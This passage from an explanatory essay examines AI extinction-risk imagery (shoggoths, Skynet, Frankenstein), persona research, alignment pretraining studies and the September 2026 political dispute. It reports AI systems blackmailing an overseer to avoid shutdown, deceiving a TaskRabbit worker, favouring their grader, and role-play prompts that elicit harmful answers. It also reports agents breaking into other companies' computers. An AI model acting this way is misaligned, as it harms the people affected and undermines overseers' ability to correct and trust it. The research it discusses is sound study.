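| Training on bad behaviour that the user asked for | No particular reason for it to be safer | Safer, because following a request is not a sign of malice |
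| A trustworthy assistant character | Not enough, because something else could override it | Enough, as long as the model stays in character |

So far the bad behaviour has mostly been recognisable, including sarcasm, crime and villains' speeches. This supports the view that the model is playing characters, though perhaps less than it seems. Marks and colleagues warn that today's tools may be better at finding features people can interpret, so researchers could be missing stranger ones.

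### How deep later training reaches

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to map the characters. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual assistant. Evaluators and consultants resembled it most, and bards, ghosts and leviathans least. In the one model where they could check, almost the same map existed before later training. Later training seems to have moved the model to one part of the map without changing the map much.

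Training also did not fix the models firmly in the assistant character. Prompts that told the models to play a harmful character got harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kind of question without the role. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about the nature of AI, also made models drift away from the assistant. When Lu and colleagues limited how far the internal activity of two models could move away from the assistant, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60% without any loss of ability, though many of the attacks still worked.

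When Lu and colleagues pushed three models very far from the assistant persona, two began to write mystical, theatrical prose. Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona, told Roose that it wanted to be free and alive. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) reports that a friend in the industry then congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", but he may only have met another character. The roles on the map even include "eldritch", Lovecraft's word for ancient horrors.

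Other research suggests that later training mostly adjusts what is already in the model. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of a model's features were new after later training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the parts of a network that make it agree with a user's stated opinion already existed in the base model. In the later version, the ten strongest had slightly more than twice the effect (0.116 against 0.051).

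But "mask" still seems the wrong word, because a mask would change only what the model writes as the assistant, and later training can also affect what it writes when it is not playing the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the message as the user, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each result about a 50% chance. The assistant's preference had affected what the model wrote as the user.

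### Could anything else have aims?

Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* recounts a LessWrong discussion in which one user asked whether there was any real shoggoth, or only "masks all the way down". Another replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. That is true, but it doesn't mean that whatever is beneath them wants anything. A computer running a chess program, for example, does all the computing but has no interest in winning.

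Outside conversations, models show few signs of a hidden agenda. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. The coin test is an exception, but the preference it revealed was a decent one and was the assistant's own. The scarcity of such signs is evidence against a shoggoth that always acts on strong aims, but much weaker evidence against one that would act only in rare situations.

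Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between the two pictures, in which training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really wouldn't know, so the system would deceive people without any of its characters lying, and checking each character's honesty would not reveal the problem.

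Reinforcement learning is the best reason to think the shoggoth could become a more accurate picture. Programs that learned Go only by playing against themselves play to win without imitating a human character. The more companies train language models on long tasks, the less those models may depend on characters from human text. The growing tendency of o3 to side with its grader could be an early sign of this, though a human character might also do anything for a good mark. Such training expanded a great deal during 2025. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had not noticed their account becoming less useful that year, but they think it could.

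Even if a language model contains only characters, it is not guaranteed to be safe, because human writing is full of ambitious and vengeful people. The problem would be easier to study, though, because researchers would know roughly what to look for. There is very little evidence of something both alien and hostile. Nearly all the hostility researchers have found in these experiments looks human.

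### Older shoggoths

Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models are shoggoths but think markets and bureaucracies are older examples. These also take in what millions of people know and do, and turn it into something simpler, such as a price or a category on a form. No single person can understand the whole of either. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the argument, Farrell (2023) says that what lies behind the monster is "what we have said and written", seen from an unfamiliar angle. He also points out that Lovecraft's monsters grew partly out of racist fears of immigrants, which is a reason to be careful about what else the image suggests.

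This reading fits the research on characters well, since the villains that models play came from human writing. It also gives a real example of something alien that does harm without malice, as when a market ruins a town. But it is less useful for judging the danger of future AI. Markets and bureaucracies, like companies, depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, and they cannot copy themselves onto another computer. Farrell and Shalizi were describing the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered questions. The comparison is weaker for agents that can work for days by themselves.

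## The Terminator, The Matrix and fiction in the training data

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* than have heard of shoggoths or paperclip maximisers. In both films machines take control from humanity, so people use them to explain the extinction argument and to make fun of it. Language models learn from text that includes the plots of these films, other science fiction and decades of speculation about dangerous AI, and some researchers think this makes the models more likely to behave badly.

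### Skynet and its robots

In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, the American military puts an AI called Skynet in charge of its nuclear weapons. Skynet uses them to start a war that kills billions of people, and its robots hunt the survivors. The survivors fight back so well that Skynet sends a robot back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

Several critics brought up *The Terminator* in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. In The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), Rich Lowry argued that people who have seen how the film ends are unlikely to give AI custody of nuclear weapons. Steven Greenhut answered Coxon in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet and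 terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and killing people. "That's just not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He was more worried about hacking and careless developers.

The extinction argument doesn't depend on terminators, so Vance may well be right about them without refuting it. It also doesn't depend on an AI hating people, which is what many people remember about Skynet. In the films, as Lowry's column mentions, Skynet turned on people after they tried to deactivate it. That is closer to the argument, because survival is the first item on the standard list of instrumental goals.

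Skynet is also a poor planner, because a nuclear war would wreck the industry it depends on. A better planner would attack only if it expected to win, so a long war against robots that people had a fair chance of winning would probably mean the AI had made a mistake.

Lowry's better objection is that an AI would have to act in the physical world to kill everyone, and that people could presumably unplug or contain one that lacked the means. This is part of the real dispute about takeover, and *The Terminator* doesn't help settle it.

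Journalists who use the comparison tend to apply it to robots. Andersen (2026), in *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden*, asked readers of the Danish newspaper B.T. whether a Terminator scenario was near, alongside a picture of robots at war. Bhattacharya (2026), in *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment*, began with a video of a dancing robot hitting a boy in the face. But military robots are worrying mainly because of what people will do to one another with them, and a robot that hits a bystander may have failed to detect him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no bodies, so anyone watching for dangerous robots would have missed them.

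### The people in the pods

In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already defeated humanity. They keep most people asleep in pods, use their bodies as a source of energy, and feed their minds a simulation of ordinary life in the late twentieth century. Hardly anyone suspects that their world is simulated. This scenario is much closer to permanent disempowerment than to extinction.

The Matrix is useful for asking whether permanent disempowerment would be so bad if people enjoyed it. One character betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life inside the simulation, with no memory of having left it. The philosopher Robert Nozick had described a similar choice in 1974, when he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. Someone who agrees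 with Nozick can regard permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone enjoys it.

The pods in The Matrix make much less sense. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off about 100 watts of heat, which can't exceed the energy in the food. The machines would do better to burn the food. They also have a form of fusion power, which makes the pods even harder to explain. An AI that didn't care about people would therefore have no reason to keep them in pods, and one that did care probably wouldn't choose to.

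The deception is easier to defend. Suppose an AI has some reason to keep people alive but expects to lose a share of its goals, the *q* defined earlier, through their interference. Keeping people content and misinformed would lower *q* and so weaken its reason to kill them.

The Matrix overstates how much knowing the truth would help people. Its heroes gain their powers by discovering the truth and can then fight the machines. In gradual disempowerment, people could know that machines make all the important decisions and still be unable to change this, because nobody needs their work any more. The film's machines do need people, which gives humanity some bargaining power that it might not have in reality.

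### Why "it sounds like science fiction" settles nothing

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people responded with the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He tried to avoid such comparisons because a screenwriter's decision is not evidence about what would happen. Writers choose events that make a good story, which usually means a villain, a hero and a fight that either could win, rather than everyone dying suddenly without learning why.

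But the same point rebuts the view that the danger can be rejected because it resembles a film. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), three decades before anyone built one, but he had also described an invasion from Mars in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Readers had to study physics and Mars to learn which of these to worry about. Lowry accepts that science fiction sometimes predicts the future correctly, so even he does not treat the resemblance as a refutation.

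Showing that a film's plot is impossible does little to lower the chance of an AI takeover. Suppose someone thinks that chance is 10%, and that one takeover in a hundred would look like *The Terminator*. If they learn that nothing like the film can happen, their estimate should fall only to about 9.9%. Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A story with robots, a virus and a secret factory may feel more convincing than the bare claim that AI could take over, but it is less likely to be true, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen.

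### What such stories reveal about people

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI wanting to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people "say more about us than they do about language models". One of her examples is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. In his account, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot.

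Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading". Harari left out that the researchers had suggested using TaskRabbit and carried out the model's steps on the web, and this omission was the main reason the story frightened his audience. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight, so the experiment is some evidence that it could deceive a person, but almost none that it would decide to do so by itself.

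Gefter is right to be suspicious, because people readily see motives in machines. But a fear can reveal something about the people who have it and still be justified. People lock their doors because they value their possessions, but also because burglars exist. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* thinks that instrumental convergence makes AI behave badly in fiction just as it would in reality. The writer goes too far in saying that any sufficiently intelligent AI would seek power, but the evidence that the July agents sought logins and computers comes from records of what they did, not from people's fears.

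### How a story could shape a model

Language models are unusual in that they can be trained on stories about themselves. If a model has learned from thousands of stories in which a cornered AI turns on its makers, and a prompt resembles the beginning of such a story, the most likely continuation may be that the AI does the same. This could happen even if the model has no wish to survive. Researchers call this possibility *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

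Models can also act on a description of a behavior without seeing any examples of it. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they then told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Later training is supposed to replace such habits with those of a helpful assistant, but it may not cover every situation. Let *w* be the probability that a model behaves as its trained assistant in some situation, and 1 − *w* the probability that it falls back on the AI characters in its training text. If the assistant does something harmful at rate *a* and those characters do so at rate *b*, then

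P(harm) = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 60%. The model then does harm about 4% of the time in a familiar situation, where *w* is 95%, and about 30% of the time in an unfamiliar one, where *w* is 50%. Developers could reduce the harm by training the assistant in more kinds of situations, which raises *w*, or by changing what the model has learned about AI in general, which lowers *b*.

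Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was probably real. He noticed that much of the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely matches what people earlier predicted online. The predictions may have been correct, researchers may find mostly what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

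### Adding and removing text about AI

Separating these explanations requires changing the training text while keeping everything else the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of this kind, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they cut about 9% of that text by removing documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems facing important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Both sets included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

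The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in only one of the two sets of scenarios.

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
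|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. But a model guessing at random would choose the harmful action half the time, and the model trained on extra documents about bad AI did no worse than that. The study is much more convincing evidence that good examples help than that bad examples make models harmful.

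Some of the benefit lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training and instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had learned from good examples then chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of a behaviour it has seen more of. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of the first stage worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The added documents lowered average scores on tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

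These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their later training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks. Good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

The study doesn't isolate fiction, because the researchers removed news and research about AI along with the stories. Fiction alone worked much less well than their other documents when they tried to improve models. Some of the stories were classics rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Much of a novel is scenery and plot, and models this small may not be able to apply a fictional companion's behavior to a question about sabotaging a successor.

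### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model handles email for an invented organisation. In one, the model learns that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in this test.

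The company wrote on X in May 2026 that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when it had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it had "most likely learned" these expectations from science fiction.

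The researchers offer two kinds of evidence. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. They also trained models on invented stories about AI with good values, none of which dealt specifically with blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

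This makes the explanation plausible, but a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Another of Anthropic's remedies contained no stories about AI in trouble, only conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%. Nobody has trained a large Claude model without science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail.

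It is also unclear why stories helped Claude so much more than they helped the models that Tice and colleagues trained. Claude is a far more capable model, and Anthropic's stories often described the AI character's reasons and inner life as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter.

Futurism's *Blame Game* mocked Anthropic for blaming the internet at large. Companies do choose what to train on, and Anthropic admitted that the later training it used at the time had not improved the behaviour. Its explanation therefore partly describes its own failure to correct what the model had learned.

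The Next Web (2026) suggested a more reassuring explanation, that the model was repeating a pattern from stories about cornered AI rather than pursuing mysterious goals of its own. This would make little difference to Kyle, since a model that imitates a blackmailer can still send a real email. But it would affect when people should expect harmful behavior. A model that imitates villains should be most dangerous when its situation resembles a story, while one that reasons about how to achieve its goals could be dangerous whenever harm would help it achieve them.

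It is hard to tell from the blackmail test whether the model copied its reasoning from fiction or worked it out. In the passage that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model wrote that it couldn't serve its assigned goal if it were shut down. Fictional machines often reason this way too, because it makes sense.

### What follows for people who write about the risk

Some people have concluded that warnings about AI are themselves dangerous and that people should stop writing them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". Results from Tice and colleagues support this. They added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about bad AI to the training data, roughly as much text as 50,000 novels. This raised the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points in one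 set of situations and not at all in the other.

AI Futures Project also expects later training to matter much more than anything a model learns from stories. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which invented documents about Claude gaming its tests made Claude more likely to game them, but fairly simple later training removed most of the effect. In Tice and colleagues' study, good examples in the early text still made a large difference after later training, which is a reason not to dismiss that text completely. But reinforcement learning can produce bad behaviour by itself, as it did in the coin-collecting program, and better stories would not remove that problem.

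Published transcripts of AI misbehavior and detailed accounts of how companies monitor their models call for more care than novels do. According to Transformer, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research during training, probably because it had learned from the transcripts. Anthropic needed extra training to stop this. Detailed accounts of monitoring could also help a model evade it. Researchers can label such material so that developers know to leave it out, and developers can filter their data or mark stories about harmful AI as bad examples. This is much more practical than getting millions of writers to agree on what not to write.

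Leaving out every mention of danger would probably be a mistake. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful, understood why it would be tempting, and decided against it.

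## How the extinction warning works on the public and in politics

Within a week in September 2026, the claim that AI could kill everyone went from one researcher's posts to a public dispute between the heads of leading AI companies and the US president. Every side used comparisons, and some people used the same one to argue for opposite policies.

### Three weeks in September

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The subject reached far more people five days later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling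 with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right.

Researchers had been giving such warnings for years, and the science writer Philip Ball wonders why people listened this time. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he suggests that unease had been building for a long time and that Coxon's posts may have been the final trigger. People had also spent the summer reading about AI agents that had broken into other companies' computers, and many were angry about data centres.

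On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons, neither of them extinction. AI had begun to speed up AI development, which might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6–12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

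Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to give evaluators access too. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

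On 14 September President Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes another post, in which he mocked the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone. He compared the warnings to those about global warming, which he also calls a scam despite the scientific evidence.

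Amodei's reasons for slowing down did not involve robots. Trump, like Vance when he dismissed Skynet, answered the most cinematic version of the warning, which was also the easiest to reject.

Congress did less than the headlines might suggest. Sanders arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to privately brief senators from both parties on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The next day, WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that opponents had blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill to provide a way to shut down dangerous AI. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the committee's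 top priority was a bill on college sports.

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). It would also create a federal agency for advanced AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules. The warnings also seem to have influenced at least one candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan. In July he proposed regulating AI through an agency like the one that approves drugs. Common Dreams reports that he later decided this did not go far enough and backed a pause.

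### Two uses of Frankenstein

In *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, Hale (2026) reported on some lawmakers' efforts to get rules for AI before the midterm elections in November. The headline captures the argument that if the people who build AI say they are losing control of it, the government should step in.

Vice President JD Vance used the same story to reach the opposite conclusion. He complained on the All-In Podcast that AI companies had built Frankenstein and now wanted "a one-world governance structure" to deal with it. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes his advice to them: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He said that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences. He also said Anthropic's newest models had made a hacking tool available while companies desperate for protection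 against it could not get the defensive tools.

Both sides agree that AI is dangerous and that its makers are responsible, but the story doesn't specify who should act. Vance assumes that companies can and should stop by themselves, while the lawmakers assume that they can't or won't.

The usual reply to Vance is that one company achieves little by stopping if its competitors continue. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of building a disastrous system. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the overall risk falls only from 9.6% to 7.8%. Victor Frankenstein had no competitors, so he could have prevented the disaster by stopping. Competition is a good reason for companies to want common rules, but it does not excuse a company that makes the danger worse while it waits for them.

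Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is a poor match for the extinction argument. The creature at first wants affection, and becomes violent after his maker and everyone else reject him. But an AI could acquire the wrong goals in training however kindly people treated it. The creature also can't copy himself, and he aims his revenge at his maker and the people close to him.

In Frankenstein, the creature asks for a female companion, and Victor begins to make one. He then imagines their descendants threatening "the very existence of the species of man" and tears the unfinished body apart. This is an early fictional case of somebody halting a technology because it might endanger humanity. Victor makes the decision alone and tells nobody, and the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and his wife. Someone could cite the episode in favor of a ban, because Victor stops, or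 in favor of regulation, because he decides in secret.

Few people who mention Frankenstein have this episode in mind. Like most people, Vance used the name for the monster, and the monster they picture probably comes from the films. To them, the comparison mainly means that a reckless inventor has made something terrible. Galbraith (2026) regards Vance's half-sceptical position as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump, in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*. That may explain why Vance chose the position, but it has no bearing on whether companies could stop by themselves.

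### The Trojan horse

Vance had used another old story on 14 September, when he said he found it a little weird that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and that it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" (quoted by Rupar, 2026). In the Greek legend, the horse looks like a gift but has soldiers hidden inside. Vance's analogy was about the companies' motives for requesting regulation, not about AI. In the same remarks, he told Americans that they "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026).

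If an AI company had a hidden motive for warning of extinction, the most obvious one would be to gain an advantage over competitors. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 25% for a start-up that earns $200 million. The large company might welcome the rule despite the cost, because it burdens the start-up more. Economists call the more general problem *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

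If the leading companies agreed to slow down together under Amodei's plan, they might preserve their lead over everyone else, and he presents it as an advantage that they would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. But Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators watch how it trains its models, whether or not other companies did the same, and that could be embarrassing and costly for Anthropic.

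Vance suspected that the companies would gain from regulation, but he did not apply the charge to Amodei. On the podcast he said that people who knew Amodei considered him earnest, and that the call for rules was "not about regulatory capture". Trump, who thought regulation would ruin the companies, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. A rule could in principle hurt every company while hurting small ones most, but neither man examined what Amodei's plan would cost anybody.

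### How a comparison can influence policy

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). They include a brain, an alien, a tool, a slave, a weapon, electricity and a pollutant. According to Maas, such comparisons can affect what engineers build, how researchers study AI, which problems politicians take up, which solutions they consider, and how courts apply the law.

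Some of his examples are practical. Campaigners helped get blinding lasers and landmines restricted by emphasizing the horrible injuries they cause, but a similar approach has worked less well against "killer robots". In a copyright case, artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests that the programs contain copies of their work. People on the other side compared the programs to an inspector who measures paintings, which suggests that the programs copy nothing.

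The comparison of AI with an ordinary product matters most for the extinction argument. If AI is a product, existing safety law seems to fit it, and officials will mostly ask whether it is safe to sell. Maas points out that this approach can miss dangers that arise during development, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

Several politicians chose images that suited the policies they wanted. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, compares AI to a caged animal, and a kill switch is a natural response to an escape. Sanders wrote to three AI executives asking their companies to pause, and quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

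| Image | What it makes prominent | Conclusion its user drew |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein, as lawmakers used it | The makers are losing control | The government should set rules |
| Frankenstein, as Vance used it | The makers chose to build it | Companies should stop or supply defences |
| Trojan horse (Vance) | Companies may have hidden motives | Be wary when they ask for regulation |
| Caged animal (Lieu) | AI can get out | Require a kill switch |
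| Nuclear weapon (Sanders) | Destruction on a huge scale | Pause development |
| Race with China (Trump) | A rival could win | Do not slow down |
| Marching robots (Trump) | The danger sounds absurd | Ignore the warning |

Few of the policy conclusions people draw from an analogy follow from the analogy alone. For example, fear of nuclear weapons led countries to sign treaties, but it also led several of them to build the weapons as fast as they could. A person who hears that AI is like a nuclear weapon may want a treaty or want their own country to build it first.

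Maas says that an analogy can't really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable if the purpose is to choose a legal category, but an analogy can still fail as evidence, as the Frankenstein analogy does.

### What experiments have found

Vivid images tend to have modest measured effects on people's opinions. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city, which described crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "beast" version were a little under 20 percentage points more likely to recommend tougher policing, though Maas notes that most people in both groups favoured policing.

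The result is also disputed. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no effect from the metaphor in follow-up experiments, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky found one again in later work. In *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, Sopory and Dillard (2002) combined many earlier experiments on metaphors and attitudes. They found an average correlation of about 0.07 between reading a metaphor instead of literal language and changing one's attitude, which would account for roughly 0.5% of the variation in people's attitudes.

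These studies give reason to doubt that any single image determined what people thought in September. RTL Today quotes Maliyka Muhammad, a New Yorker, who said "We unleashed the beast" and wanted steps to rein it in. The word "beast" fits a policy of restraint, but she may have chosen it because she already wanted AI under control.

The best direct evidence about extinction warnings comes from the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Critics had long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed different groups headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits, then asked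 participants how concerned they were about each kind of risk.

Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. In every case, participants worried more about present harms than about extinction.

The experiments measured what individuals said soon after reading some headlines, not how newspapers use their space or how Congress uses its time. Both are more limited than a person's capacity for concern. A committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. In September, though, the Senate's technology committee had apparently scheduled no hearings on either subject, so attention to extinction doesn't explain why it had none on hiring software.

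No published experiment seems to compare the main images used to convey the extinction argument. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same argument with Frankenstein, a paperclip maximiser, a shoggoth or no image, and then ask how likely they think extinction is and which policies they support. They would need to ask again some weeks later, since a brief change of opinion does not matter much. They should also test whether people understood the argument, because an image could raise concern but leave people with a mistaken idea of the danger, such as an AI that hates them.

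### What the polls show

Pollsters ask about AI in several ways, and people often treat the answers as interchangeable. The mildest questions are about general feelings. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. These answers are poor evidence that people expect a catastrophe, because respondents could be concerned about their jobs, their children's schoolwork or fake videos.

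A newer AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, is closer to Amodei's call for a slower pace and suggests that many Americans would be sympathetic to it. But people can think AI is developing too fast because of electricity bills or unemployment, without having thought about extinction.

Few pollsters ask about extinction directly. YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In mid-2025, 43% were, although AI had become much more capable in between.

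Even this question does not measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might be very concerned, since 1% is a high chance of everyone dying, and someone who thinks extinction is likely but unavoidable might say they try not to worry. The wording also raises a possibility that some respondents may not have considered. A better survey would first ask people to name their main worries about AI, then ask for the probability of extinction over a specific period.

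Support for strict policies can be higher than concern about extinction. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for this position, and "until proven safe" is an easy condition to accept when the question mentions no drawbacks. The result still shows why politicians can oppose superintelligence without first convincing voters that it would kill them.

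None of these figures measures how Coxon's resignation affected public opinion. A hundred million people may have seen his posts, but they did not necessarily believe them. Pollsters would need answers to the same question from just before and just after 8 September, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of his warning from the effects of Amodei's essay, Trump's reply and the news about rogue agents.

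### Whom the warning serves

Ball makes the broadest criticism. He argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story, with help from a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. In his account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who make things the rest of us can't understand. The claim that AI might kill everyone flatters these men because it implies that only a genius could build something so dangerous. Journalists then treat them as the natural experts on whether AI will kill everyone. Ball thinks the right reply is to challenge this framing rather than argue about probabilities.

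An expert in training language models may know little about war, government or how societies cope with disasters, all of which affect the chance of extinction. When Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god," when she could have asked how he had arrived at that figure.

The claim that the industry invented the story is much weaker. Butler, Wiener and Good described versions of the danger before there was an AI industry, and Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who did not run AI companies. Even if every warning came from someone with shares in an AI company, people would still need to know whether such systems can be controlled, and they could learn that only from evidence about the systems.

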